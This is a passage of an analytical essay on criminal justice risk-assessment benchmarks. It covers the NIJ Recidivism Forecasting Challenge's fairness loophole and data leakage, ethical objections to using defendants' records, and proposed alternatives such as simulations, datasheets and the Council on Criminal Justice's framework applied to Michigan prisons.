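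Flagging nobody appears to have been common, judging by White and colleagues' figures. Of the 30 winning fairness entries, 15 received no penalty, and two groups are unlikely to have exactly equal false positive rates unless both rates are zero. Much of the winners' apparent fairness probably came from this practice, though the National Institute of Justice, in its public summary, took their small penalties as a sign that models had become fairer as they became more accurate.

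### Clues about the future

Carroll and colleagues found a more serious problem, called leakage, which affected accuracy as well as fairness. Some of the data revealed the outcomes that contestants were supposed to predict.

The clues were in supervision records, such as drug tests and employment. The institute left these records out of the test data in the first round, because a parole officer would not have them when someone leaves prison, and added them in the second round. But White and colleagues explain that the figures were averages over all three years of supervision, so a team forecasting arrests in the second year could use information from the third year.

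Carroll and colleagues found that almost nobody had a new arrest if the share of days they worked was more than three times their number of jobs per year. They could not fully explain this pattern, but their suspicion that some records continued until about 2020 offers a simple reason for it. For anyone with at least one job, the condition can be true only if the record covers more than three years, and a record that long suggests that no arrest cut it short. For example, someone who worked every day and held one job in four years would have a share of 1, which is more than three times their 0.25 jobs per year.

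Patterns of this kind revealed the outcome for 1,726 people, or 18.4 percent of the third-round training data. Porter and Mohler also found that people with missing employment figures never had a new arrest, so they set the forecast for everyone in this group to zero. That was a sound way to win the contest, but a parole officer could not use this pattern because it did not exist until after the period being forecast.

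Carroll and colleagues concluded that every leading model in the contest did well because of leaked information, and they advised against using any of them. This conclusion is too broad, because the first-round test data did not yet include supervision records, so forecasts in that round could not use them. The conclusion is well supported for the later rounds, where clues about the outcome accounted for 72 percent of the influence on the forecasts of the team's own best model.

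### What the critics and the institute concluded

Jegede and colleagues, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union and its New York affiliate, brought these problems together in their critique. One of them, Aaron Horowitz, also co-wrote the paper by Bao and colleagues. They object to the arbitrary cutoff and to using arrests as the outcome, an objection that applies to most court datasets. By their count, seven of the 26 winning papers questioned whether the results were reliable or useful. Another winning entry, *DataRobot Model*, states that its model is not meant for real use.

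Jegede and colleagues raise a concern about two facts that teams could use: the risk score Georgia had already given each parolee, and the parolee's level of supervision. Through a public records request, they learned that the state had designed its score to predict new arrests. A high score leads to closer supervision, which gives officers more chances to discover an offence. A model that learns from these facts may therefore partly be predicting how closely the state watches someone.

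They also question the expertise of some winners. One team that received $6,000 described its members as engineers unfamiliar with research on recidivism, and wrote that a convict "has the choice to come back to jail". A student who won $15,000 thought the potential of deep learning in this field was self-evident. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results*, that student's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.288, worse than giving everyone a 50 percent chance, but won because there were no other student entries in the round.

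Jegede and colleagues believe that the contest would have looked very different, or would not have taken place, if people on parole had helped to design it. They found no sign that the institute had consulted the people in the data. Parolees could have explained how close supervision leads to arrests. But a statistician with time to test the rules could have found both the loophole and the leak. Jegede and colleagues also overstate how completely the formula hid racial disparities. Most entries received a fairness penalty, including 50 of the 57 that made forecasts for men in the first round.

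The institute reviewed the winning papers in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025). It found no practical difference between the winners' scores and concluded that simple models had done about as well as complex ones, which is probably the contest's most useful result. It therefore advised agencies to prefer simple models that they can explain.

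The margins were small. In the third round, the top two large teams had average Brier scores of 0.13048 and 0.13052. Wheeler's *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* estimated how much scores would change if the institute had happened to choose different people for the test data. In 1,000 simulations of the small-team ranking for men in the first round, the actual winner came first only 43 percent of the time. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all four leading entries varied as much as two of Wheeler's own models. The claim of "no practical difference" is less convincing for men in the second round, where the best winning entry had 8.5 percent less error than the worst, though the best may have made better use of the leak.

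Another of the institute's lessons is doubtful. The 2025 review reports that prior felony arrests mattered most in the first year, while employment and drug testing became more important later. It therefore suggests that parole officers reassess people during supervision. But the leak was in the employment and drug-testing data. The review, published more than a year after Jegede and colleagues complained that the institute had not discussed the leak, acknowledges that possible "leakiness" could have exaggerated the importance of some variables, but it keeps the recommendation. Reassessing people may be a good idea, but this contest is weak evidence for it.

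### Which faults a better contest could avoid

Several of these faults were design mistakes. The institute could have prevented the leak by giving each team only what a parole officer would have known on the date of the forecast. It could also have made rankings more stable by asking for the algorithms themselves and testing them on many random samples, as Wheeler recommends.

The fairness formula is harder to repair. Carroll and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff at the average arrest rate, about 30 percent in the first year, but Mohler and Porter's results show that capping would still do well. Circo and Wheeler propose adding the penalty to the Brier score instead of multiplying:

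new score = Brier score + λ × difference in false positive rates

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and lower scores are better. They suggest a λ of 0.1. With the original cutoff, Mohler and Porter's figures give about 0.194 for ordinary regression and 0.192 for capped regression, so capping would still win.

Making both changes works better. At a cutoff of 0.3, the new formula gives about 0.202 for capped regression, because the lower cap makes it less accurate, and 0.194 for regression with high forecasts for Black parolees lowered. The second method, which flags some people, would then beat the first, which flags nobody. But it lowers forecasts only for Black parolees, so two people with identical records could receive different forecasts because of their race. Mohler and Porter acknowledge that this violates individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar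 scores, so closing the loophole brings back the disagreement about what fairness means.

The incompatibility between ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's explains only part of the disparity in false positive rates in Georgia, where the base rates were close. In the first year, 31 percent of Black parolees and 28 percent of white parolees had a new arrest. If ordinary regression had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of new arrests in each, this gap would have produced a false positive rate of about 40 percent for Black parolees, compared with 35.4 percent for white parolees. The actual rate for Black parolees was 48.5 percent. Most of the disparity therefore came from differences in how the model performed for the two groups, which developers may be able to reduce.

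Choosing a cutoff for a contest also means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. A cutoff of 0.5 makes sense if a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful. A cutoff of 0.3 implies that missing a new arrest is about 2.3 times as bad as flagging someone needlessly (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Neither cutoff is right for every agency. If officials use the forecasts to impose curfews, the main worry is restricting people who would not have been arrested again. If they use them to offer places in drug treatment, the main worry is overlooking people who need help. Georgia's data can't settle which mistake to penalise more, because that depends on how an agency plans to use the forecasts.

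## Ethical objections to benchmarking people under state control

The fifth premise in the case against court benchmarks is that they affect people who have little say in them. Many complaints that critics make on those people's behalf are about accuracy, such as the complaint that police arrest some groups too readily. Imagining a benchmark with no errors helps separate these complaints from ethical objections.

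### A benchmark with perfect records

Suppose a county knows every offence its defendants committed after release, including those the police never discovered. It also knows what the people it kept in jail would have done if released. The county doesn't have to use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and no outcomes are missing.

Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, imagines a tool that also predicts perfectly. Because it makes no mistakes, it meets both ProPublica's standard of fairness and Northpointe's. If 400 of 1,000 Black defendants and 250 of 1,000 white defendants would reoffend, a court that jails everyone the tool flags would jail Black defendants at 1.6 times the rate of white defendants. Green argues that segregation, underfunded schools and the war on drugs have contributed to crime among Black Americans, so the court would be punishing people partly for the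 effects of earlier injustice.

The 400 crimes would have victims too, which is a good reason to act on the predictions. But the court could offer drug treatment or housing instead of jail. Green's objection is therefore mainly to what courts do with a score, and it would apply equally to a judge whose predictions were always right.

Other objections would apply even if predictions were accurate. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed courts to detain people before trial to prevent future crimes. Justices Marshall and Brennan thought this violated fundamental rights, and if they were right, better predictions would not make it acceptable. The organiser Parrish-Wright told The Intercept (2020) that statistical predictions "rob people of their individual stories". Even a perfectly accurate risk score would reduce a person to a number, although a judge who listened to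 the defendant could partly make up for that.

### Consent and withdrawal

The argument from consent is that researchers should not test software on people's records without their permission, particularly when those people had no choice about being recorded. Fabris and colleagues think it likely that the people in the COMPAS data did not consent, and know of no study of how the dataset affects them. They note that public arrest records can harm people socially and financially. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets, the dataset names the people in it, specifies no licence and has not changed since 2017. Someone arrested once in 2013, at 19, could still be named in a file that researchers download today. Even if ProPublica deleted the file, other people would have copies.

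Perfect records would make this problem worse, because they would reveal more about each person. But always requiring researchers to get consent would also protect the state from scrutiny. Courts open their records partly so the public can check how officials use their power. ProPublica needed defendants' names and dates of birth to match their scores to later charges. If it had used only the records of people who consented, it would have missed those who were hard to find or unwilling to take part, and its results might have been misleading.

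Privacy rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) uses California prison records to produce evidence for people who challenge their sentences under the state's Racial Justice Act. The researchers obtained the records under a public records law, which let them share their analyses without a formal agreement with an agency. But the law's privacy restrictions exclude health information, which makes it harder to identify mitigating circumstances. The state also withholds data on credits that prisoners earn for rehabilitation, although the paper argues that releasing this data would not compromise anyone's privacy.

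This reply defends ProPublica's investigation better than it defends the later benchmark papers, because ProPublica was checking a tool that officials used on the defendants. A paper showing that one algorithm is half a percentage point more accurate than another usually doesn't help the defendants, and the comparison can be made without knowing their names.

Face recognition tests raise a problem of consent even though their labels are fairly reliable, since agencies usually know whose face is in a photograph. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' algorithms on images from government files. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals taken without consent* describes research by Nikki Stevens, Jacqueline Wernimont and Os Keyes, who say the images include exploited children and visa applicants.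 A 2019 test used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to Privacy SOS, a website about surveillance. Some came from an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. By 2023, NIST's rankings included a mugshot category, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the company Idemia had correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces.

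The 2019 test also found that the algorithms performed especially poorly on the faces of darker-skinned women. This gave critics strong evidence against police use of the technology, so a benchmark built without consent can still help people like those in it. A test with volunteers might have found the same problem, but it would have included far fewer faces.

The lack of consent is therefore a reason to set conditions on using court data, but not to ban its use. Researchers should remove names, delete a person's record if a court seals it, and use real people's records only when simulated data would not be adequate. The last condition alone would rule out much of the routine use of the COMPAS data.

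### Measuring defendants but not officials

The COMPAS data describe defendants but don't identify the judges who decided their cases, and perfect records of reoffending wouldn't fill that gap. *Studying up* (Barabas and colleagues, 2020) argues that fairness researchers should study the people who hold power in the courts instead of those subject to it, a practice its title borrows from anthropology. A researcher who asks which defendants will miss court treats their behaviour as the problem, and may never ask whether judges set bail that people can't afford. *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021) adds that predicting risk brings more scrutiny to the people the justice system already targets most.

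Records about defendants can also reveal how officials treat them, if the records show who made each decision. Manchanda and colleagues found that the Texas magistrates they studied often followed simple rules, but that the rules differed between magistrates, so defendants received unequal treatment. They suggest that courts could use such findings to train judges and write common guidelines. If researchers refused to work with court data, they would leave these decisions unexamined.

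Researchers can correct one-sided data by including officials, as one project did when it used court records to score judges instead of defendants. But *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, which describes that project, warns that court data can be very hard to get even when they are legally public. Agencies that supply data for a benchmark should therefore have to include information about their own decisions. This requirement is demanding, but it would make the data more useful and is not a reason to stop collecting them.

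### Taking over the aims of an earlier task

Researchers who reuse a benchmark also reuse its task. Bao and colleagues object that this can commit them to preventing crime by confining people, without any argument for that aim. *Forks Over Knives* describes a similar criticism, that risk tools help officials decide where to put "risky" people instead of helping those people change.

Bao and colleagues describe researchers copying a task with little thought for what it means. Some papers use a definition of fairness that assumes everyone wants the "positive" label, but apply it to data in which that label means "high risk". Others count being granted bail as a good outcome, even though many defendants can't pay it and stay in jail.

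The choice of aim determines which harms count. Green points out that releasing someone always looks bad if near-term crime is the only concern, because people in jail can't commit crimes outside it. But Green also cites evidence that jail increases later offending. Suppose that detaining 100 people until trial prevents ten crimes but leads to 12 later ones, because some of the 100 lose their jobs. A researcher who stops counting at the trial date will see only the benefit. Perfect crime records over a longer period would include the 12 later crimes, but not the lost jobs or the effects on the defendants' children.

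A focus on risk may also change how judges treat poverty, which can make a defendant seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* concludes that giving judges risk information may have led them to treat poverty as a reason for prison instead of a reason against it. More accurate scores would not prevent this if poor defendants were more likely to reoffend.

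Courts can also use predictions to help people, for example by sending reminders or providing childcare to those likely to miss a hearing. But a label chosen for one aim may not suit another. Records of missed hearings don't show whom childcare would help, just as arrest records don't show whom bail would deter. The objection therefore supports another condition, that researchers state and defend their aim and choose a label that fits it. Someone who openly argues for detaining a few very violent people has met this condition, even if others reject the argument.

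### Laufer's case against criminal risk

Laufer, who modelled how repeated assessments can cause the risks of people who start with the same risk to diverge, wants to abandon criminal risk as a category. If jail makes people more likely to be convicted again, the state has helped to create the risk it measures, even though the word "risk" suggests a fact about a person that exists before the state does anything. The state can then use the effects of one punishment to justify the next. Perfect records would not solve this problem, because the later crimes would be real.

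The possibility that detention raises the risk of later crime is a good reason not to treat risk as a fixed trait, but a weaker reason to stop estimating it. A patient who catches an infection in hospital still needs an accurate diagnosis, even though the hospital is responsible. Similarly, a judge deciding whether to release someone accused of threatening a partner has to consider what that person might do. Without the category of risk, the judge would probably still guess, and nobody could check the guess. If detention does raise that risk, courts should measure the effect and count it as a harm of detention.

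### Making detention look legitimate

Green's argument about legitimacy is a stronger case for a ban. Risk assessments help courts decide whom to jail, but not whether jail is the right response. They make these decisions look neutral and scientific, which makes the practice of jailing people easier to defend. A good benchmark result could add to this effect. Better data would strengthen the objection, because perfect scores would be more persuasive than those from COMPAS.

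Green compares risk assessments to the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, in which Congress tried to reduce racial disparities by limiting judges' discretion. The law shifted much of the judges' power to prosecutors, and imprisonment and racial disparities increased. The comparison shows that a reform meant to make procedures fairer can backfire, but not that an appearance of neutrality was the cause.

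Esthappan's interviews provide more direct evidence. Judges cited scores to defend punitive decisions, and at least one cited them to defend a release. Esthappan adds that errors in the scores can damage judges' credibility. However, these judges were citing tools that their own courts used, and there is much less evidence that research benchmarks affect what happens in court. The closest case is the Recidivism Forecasting Challenge, because a justice agency ran it and presented the results as a sign of progress on fairness.

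Measurement can also make a tool look less legitimate. ProPublica's investigation made COMPAS a famous example of a biased algorithm, but the legal effect was limited. Green notes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

An August 2026 paper by Branford and Kraft offers a way to think about harms that no single researcher causes. It is about AI benchmarks in general, not criminal justice. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people can produce structural injustice by following accepted rules, often with good intentions. If the spread of the COMPAS data harms defendants at all, it fits this description, because the data spread through ordinary publishing habits.

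Branford and Kraft call the injustice in AI benchmarking avoidable, because large AI companies have the power to change the system but have not. They argue that it involves four of Young's five forms of oppression. Large companies profit from other people's efforts to improve scores (exploitation), while research that doesn't suit the rankings gets little recognition (marginalisation). Many people must accept standards they can't challenge (powerlessness), and the standards of dominant groups are treated as universal (cultural imperialism). In their account, the main victims are data workers, users and researchers with few resources.

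Of these four, powerlessness applies most clearly to defendants, who have no control over the labels or metrics in a court benchmark. Young's fifth form, violence, seems more relevant to jails than to most uses of AI, but Branford and Kraft discuss it only in a footnote, where they suggest that benchmarks indirectly legitimize systems that promote violence. They give no example from the courts, so their paper helps explain how benchmarks could contribute to injustice in criminal justice but adds no evidence that they do.

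Branford and Kraft want regulators to require repeated local evaluations of specific uses and to give people a chance to challenge the results, but they do not call for an end to benchmarking. They also warn that including marginalised groups can be superficial if those groups' own ideas of success don't count. By that standard, people on parole would need a say in what a contest measured and whether it took place, not just an invitation to comment on a finished one.

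### Reform and abolition

Whether the legitimacy argument justifies a ban depends on whether detention and prison deserve any legitimacy at all. Reformists and abolitionists disagree about this.

Reformists want to make the system fairer and reduce its use of jail. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026) summarises the case that algorithms are more efficient and consistent than people, with some evidence that they are also better at identifying low-risk defendants. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) quotes the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, which acknowledged concerns about racial bias and saw the tool as part of the answer. Green (2018) quotes a 2017 statement in which some criminal defence organisations agreed, saying that such concerns should "guide protocols" for risk assessment, not deter its use.

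Abolitionists want a society without prisons. Green describes this as a long-term project that does not involve closing every prison at once. The project includes ending the death penalty, no longer using criminal records to deny people housing or the vote, and spending more on education and healthcare. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes the abolitionist view that the justice system maintains existing power structures by over-policing and over-imprisoning marginalised communities. On this view, making prisons more humane without building alternatives may help them survive. *Fairness Deconstructed* cites a statement by more than 100 civil rights and community organisations against pretrial risk assessment, and calls for abolitionist activism before AI becomes entrenched in the justice system.

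Bao and colleagues describe the choice as one between reducing harm now and avoiding "the cost of legitimizing existing structures". They do not take a side but insist that anyone who develops a risk assessment algorithm has entered this debate.

Abolitionists and reformists come closest to agreeing about truly dangerous people. Slobogin's *The Minimalist Alternative to Abolitionism* (2024), which defends reform, notes that ending the present system might still leave some prisons and policing for the "dangerous few". Someone would have to decide who belonged to that group, and failing to check how often those decisions were wrong would be hard to justify.

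Abolitionists can reply that officials will not keep the group small. Green describes how several New Jersey defendants facing gun charges were released and then rearrested. The attorney general's office then pressed the courts to change the risk assessment so that it recommended detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, US immigration authorities changed their risk assessment tool to recommend detention in every case. These examples support the abolitionists' distrust of risk assessment as a route to reform. They are weaker evidence against benchmarks, because the officials disregarded the predictions and could have done so however accurate they were.

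Someone who believes that jailing people for predicted crimes is always wrong should not build a benchmark to help courts do it, just as an opponent of the death penalty might refuse to help choose whom to execute. That is a valid argument for prohibition, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks some preventive detention is justified. It also does not rule out measuring what courts do. Green rejects risk assessment as a path to reform, but still wants researchers to study the justice system's institutions and officials and to use statistics to show how seemingly neutral procedures produce unequal results.

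## What interdisciplinary scholars propose instead

Like Green, many critics of court benchmarks still want researchers to study the courts with statistics. They have proposed stricter habits for people who use court data, more research on what would help defendants, and evaluations of each tool in the agency that plans to use it.

### Stricter habits for researchers

Bao and colleagues end their paper by warning computer scientists against drawing broad conclusions about criminal justice from these datasets alone. They say researchers who want to improve risk assessment should work with people who study the courts, ask a dataset's creators how they built it, and describe what could go wrong if a court adopted their method.

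This work is slow because access to court records can take months to arrange, and a researcher may spend years building relationships with the agencies that hold them. Nobody can do that in a one-week rebuttal period, so Bao and colleagues also want conferences to change. Organisers could set rules for the acceptable use of court data, and reviewers could encourage a well-designed simulation in place of the COMPAS data.

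In a simulation, the researcher invents a population, decides who reoffends and how often police catch them, and gives the algorithm only the resulting arrest records. The researcher can then compare the algorithm's predictions with who actually reoffended, which is impossible with the COMPAS data.

Suppose a researcher simulates the two groups from the earlier example, in which 300 of 1,000 people reoffend in each group but police arrest 150 of them in group A and 90 in group B. Then 850 people in group A and 910 in group B have no new arrest. A fairness method adjusts a tool until it flags 20 percent of the people with no new arrest in each group, which is 170 people in group A and 182 in group B. The false positive rates measured from arrest records are then equal.

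But some of the people with no new arrest did reoffend. If the tool flags 60 percent of those uncaught reoffenders, they account for 90 of the 170 flagged people with no new arrest in group A and 126 of the 182 in group B. The remaining 80 and 56 are the real mistakes. Each group has 700 people who did not reoffend, so the true false positive rates are 11 percent in group A and 8 percent in group B. The researcher can rerun the simulation with smaller differences in policing to learn how uneven policing can be before the method fails. Bao and colleagues call this "assumption stability" and think computer scientists are well equipped to study it.

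A weakness of simulation is that researchers can design one that suits their method. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues guarded against this by simulating reoffending under a range of assumptions, including some that favoured the more complex model. A conference could go further and publish a shared set of simulated courts that authors could not adjust. This would be a full benchmark with correct labels, and the objections about privacy and consent would not apply because it would involve no real defendants. It would support claims only about algorithms, because none of its data would come from a real court.

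### Datasheets and reporting standards

Bao and colleagues also asked for datasheets, which are standard documents explaining how a dataset was collected and what its limits are. *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets* (Zilka and colleagues, 2022) provides them for 15 datasets and compares the datasets' size, population coverage and potential uses, partly to make researchers aware of data other than the few well-known benchmarks.

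A good datasheet records choices that can't be seen in the data alone. For example, a count of past convictions may include conduct that is now legal, and a missed court date may stay on someone's record forever or expire after a few years. The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood, and the answer depends on what people consider crime. The COMPAS data also classify Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity. Readers who know this will interpret racial comparisons more cautiously.

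However, researchers can ignore a datasheet. Barenstein published a correction to ProPublica's file in 2019, yet a paper from 2026 appears to use the uncorrected data. Datasheets would have more effect if reviewers asked authors how they dealt with each known fault.

Psychologists who study risk instruments have more demanding standards. One set of guidelines lists 50 items that a published study should report so that readers can compare studies. Psychologists also test discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is how well a score separates people who are later arrested from those who are not. Psychologists use "calibration" to mean how closely the predicted risk matches the observed risk, while computer scientists use it to mean that a score implies the same risk for different groups. If a tool gives some Black and white defendants a 30 percent risk, and police rearrest 10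 percent of each group, the tool is calibrated in the computer scientists' sense but not in the psychologists'.

The psychologists' test matters in court because a label such as "high risk" can mean different things. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of rearrest for people labeled high risk ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the instrument.

*Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* shows what a broad local evaluation can add. The researchers consulted probation staff in 43 agencies and examined whether the LS/CMI was usable and reliable, as well as whether it predicted reoffending. They found that it predicted reoffending only weakly to moderately. A benchmark could have measured the accuracy of those predictions, but not how staff found using the instrument.

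These standards fall short because they regulate how researchers report a study more than what counts as a good result. According to Bao and colleagues, the field considers an AUC above 0.65 reasonable for deployment. Given pairs of one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, a tool with an AUC of 0.65 ranks the wrong person as riskier in about 35 of every 100. COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.70 for new arrests in the Broward County data, would pass. Researchers could report all 50 items, use arrests as their label and conclude that a tool was ready for court without considering whether the court should use it.

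### Asking what would help

In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Barabas and colleagues argue that the main ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, more than its accuracy or bias. They want researchers to use machine learning to look for possible causes of crime and then test them, so that courts can reduce risk instead of just predicting it.

Court reminders are a simple example of an intervention. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested them on people summoned for low-level offences in New York City. A redesigned summons form, which made the important information easier to see, reduced missed court dates by 13 percent. Text messages reduced them by 21 percent. If 400 of 1,000 people would otherwise have missed court, the text messages would lead 84 more people to turn up.

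This research aims to get people to court, whatever their reasons for missing it, so records of missed court dates suit it well even though they are a poor measure of flight. Researchers can send messages to a random half of the people and compare how often each half misses court, without giving anyone a risk score.

Reminders won't help a judge decide whether to release someone accused of threatening a partner, though, and their effect in low-level cases may not carry over to felonies. Prediction can also be useful when help is scarce, such as when a county has money for only 50 childcare places and must decide who should get them.

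The *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), a set of recommendations on AI in criminal justice, offers a compromise. It accepts using data about someone's home, job or family to recommend support, but not to justify detention or closer supervision. It also suggests using data to inform policy, for instance by showing that defendants in certain large groups are rarely dangerous. A county could then release everyone in such a group without scoring them individually. But a promise to use data only for support needs to be legally binding, as Louisiana's change in the use of TIGER shows.

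Green proposes an approach called substantive algorithmic fairness. If one group has a higher risk because of earlier injustice, Green wants reformers to reduce that inequality, or the harm that follows from a high score, before asking whether an algorithm could help. In the earlier example, the perfect tool flagged 150 more Black defendants than white ones. If the court responded to each flag by offering housing or drug treatment instead of jail, Black defendants would receive 150 more offers of help than white defendants.

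Green's approach requires more than any single agency can deliver. A pretrial office can't repair the effects of segregation, and replacing jail with help means accepting that some people will commit crimes while free. The approach also has no agreed metric, so people with different ideas of justice will reach different answers. Still, a pretrial office can often influence what happens after a high score, and that may affect defendants more than a small gain in accuracy would.

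*Fairness Deconstructed*, by Movva, asks whether data science could help explain the root causes of marginalisation. Such research might eventually do more good than any risk score, but it would take years, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime.

Barabas and colleagues have also applied risk assessment to judges. *Studying up* presents a score that estimates how likely a judge was to set unaffordable bail without following due process. Judges could object that the score reduces them to a number and that court records leave out their reasons. Defendants make much the same complaints about COMPAS. These objections would be strong if a court used the score to discipline judges, but they matter less if the purpose is to draw attention to officials' decisions.

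*Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* (2021) examines both a tool and the officials who use it. Pennsylvania's prison system redacts the tool's formula, so few outsiders have analysed it. The researchers used statistics to recreate the formula, looked for bias, and began to study when staff override the tool's scores.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's framework

Other proposals focus on the agency that wants to buy a tool. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, set up a task force on AI whose members include police and prison officials, researchers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. According to the Council, Kristian Lum, who co-wrote the paper with Bao and colleagues, is a member.

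The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) has five phases. An agency defines the problem, classifies the tool by risk and opportunity, negotiates a contract, introduces the tool, and then monitors it, formally reassessing it at least once a year. The framework is broader than the protocol by Coston and colleagues, which focuses on whether a model is valid for a decision.

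In the first phase, the agency has to explain how the tool would solve the problem and why a solution without AI would not work as well. If it can't, the Council advises it to pause.

The second phase begins with six questions that can rule a tool out. They include whether the tool makes decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review, and whether it impairs someone's right to contest a decision. If any answer is yes, the agency may proceed only if it can document that it has removed the problem or fully mitigated the risk.

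The agency then rates the tool's risk and opportunity. Any tool that influences arrest, detention, sentencing or parole is likely to count as a substantial risk. Opportunity depends on whether the tool improves on existing practice, how good the evidence is, whether staff and the community support it, and what it costs. The Council wants agencies to compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same resources, not with doing nothing. The two ratings lead to one of four recommendations.

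| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Proceed carefully, with extra safeguards | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Proceed with standard safeguards | Weigh costs and benefits first |

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to prison classification, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and software that drafts police reports. These uses are hypothetical, and the Council does not mean to endorse or reject any product.

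### Applying the questions to Michigan's prisons

*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) describes a new prison classification system that Michigan was due to begin testing in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The state places prisoners in one of four security levels, which affect how freely they can move and whether they can take part in activities such as vocational training. The new system, developed with the non-profit Recidiviz, can analyse data continuously instead of at scheduled intervals.

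The Council first asks what specific problem the tool would solve. Michigan's corrections department points to a national increase in violence. Between 2019 and 2024, assaults on prison staff rose by 77 percent and assaults between prisoners by 54 percent. The Council would also want to know how much violence had risen in Michigan, why, and what the state had already tried. If the cause was a shortage of officers, a better classification system might do little to reduce violence.

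The expected benefit is also unclear. Cartwright reports that officials expect predictions of future violence to be about 30 percent more accurate, but that the public announcement does not explain how they calculated this figure. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) instead gives 30 percent as a goal for reducing the risk of violence, which is a different claim.

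Suppose 100 people in a prison would each commit one assault next year if nobody intervened. The old system places 40 of them in high security and the new one places 52 there, an improvement of 30 percent. If high security prevents half of their assaults, it prevents 20 under the old system and 26 under the new one. Assaults fall from 80 to 74, a drop of only 7.5 percent.

Checking the predictions afterwards could also mislead, because the 26 people whose assaults the prison prevented would look like false positives. Michigan therefore needs to compare assaults in the pilot prisons with assaults in similar prisons that keep the old system. Choosing the pilot prisons at random, much as Dane County chose which hearings had a printout, would make the comparison more convincing. If the state picked its most violent prisons after an unusually bad year, assaults might fall even if the new system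 had no effect.

Under the Council's definitions, the tool is a substantial risk because it affects access to programmes. Its opportunity rating is harder to decide, but on public evidence alone I would rate it low because outsiders cannot check the 30 percent figure. The recommendation would then be to generally avoid the system. Michigan may have better evidence that it has not published.

This result points to a problem in the framework. Evidence from a pilot can justify a high opportunity rating, but the agency doesn't run its own pilot until two phases later, after it has signed a contract. The first agency to try a new tool will therefore struggle to justify it. A sensible solution would be to allow a small pilot to collect evidence, provided the agency decides beforehand which results would end the pilot.

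The existing system matters too, because the Council wants agencies to judge whether AI makes current practice better or worse. *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* (Severson, Guerin and colleagues, 2024) examined prison classification tools that the state had not validated since 2003. When an agency rejects a new tool, prisoners can remain subject to an old one that nobody has checked for two decades.

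A test on past records could show whether Michigan's new system predicts recorded violence better than the old one, and whether it predicts equally well for different racial groups, but much of what the Council asks can only be answered with other evidence.

| Question for the agency | What could answer it in Michigan |
|---|---|
| Why would a solution without AI not work as well? | A comparison with other uses of the money, such as hiring officers |
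| Can people contest the decision? | The appeal rules, and whether prisoners can see the data behind their security level |
| Do the people who bear the risks also benefit? | Records of who became safer and who lost access to classes |
| Do staff and affected people see value in the tool? | Interviews with officers, prisoners and their families |
| Can staff override a recommendation? | Written rules, training and a log of overrides |
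| Who is accountable for the system? | A named official |
| Can the agency end the contract? | The terms it agreed with the developer |

Even a perfect accuracy score would leave every question in this table open.

### Cost and comparison

An assessment like this takes staff, time and expertise. The Council's framework has ten appendices of worksheets, guidance and templates. For high-risk tools, it recommends adding a sector specialist and community representatives to a team that already includes a legal expert. A state prison system might manage that, but a small county jail probably could not. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026) warn that thousands of under-resourced agencies lack the expertise to evaluate AI tools rigorously, while companies market directly to their staff. They see a risk that oversight will be uneven and superficial.

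The Council acknowledges this problem and suggests exploring shared review bodies, pooled technical help and lists of pre-approved vendors. Sharing makes sense for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether the developer's test data leaked the outcome. Each agency would still need to examine its own population, rules and staff. Lists of approved vendors are riskier because they could encourage the Portability Trap that Selbst and colleagues described, where one county assumes a tool will work because it worked in another.

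Governments could also settle some questions in law for every agency, so that each doesn't have to decide them separately. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published in October, completes the first comprehensive study of how Canada's criminal justice system uses and regulates AI. The commission consulted people across the justice system and made 29 recommendations, according to its *Project Overview*.

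A second criticism is that contextual assessments can't be compared. The Council lets each team decide how much weight to give evidence, cost and local support, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. Sometimes they should, because one may have a better alternative. But it would be hard to tell whether they disagreed for a good local reason or because one assessment was careless.

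The Council on Criminal Justice partly addresses this by asking each team to write a memo explaining which factors it weighted most heavily. Its template, *Appendix E* (2026), advises treating the memo as a public record, with appropriate protection for confidential information. Agencies could make the memos more useful by reporting the same few measures in each. For prison classification, one might be the number of violent incidents each system would have predicted if both placed the same number of people in high security. Other agencies could then compare those figures and read the local reasons for the weighting separately.

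### Taking part without deciding

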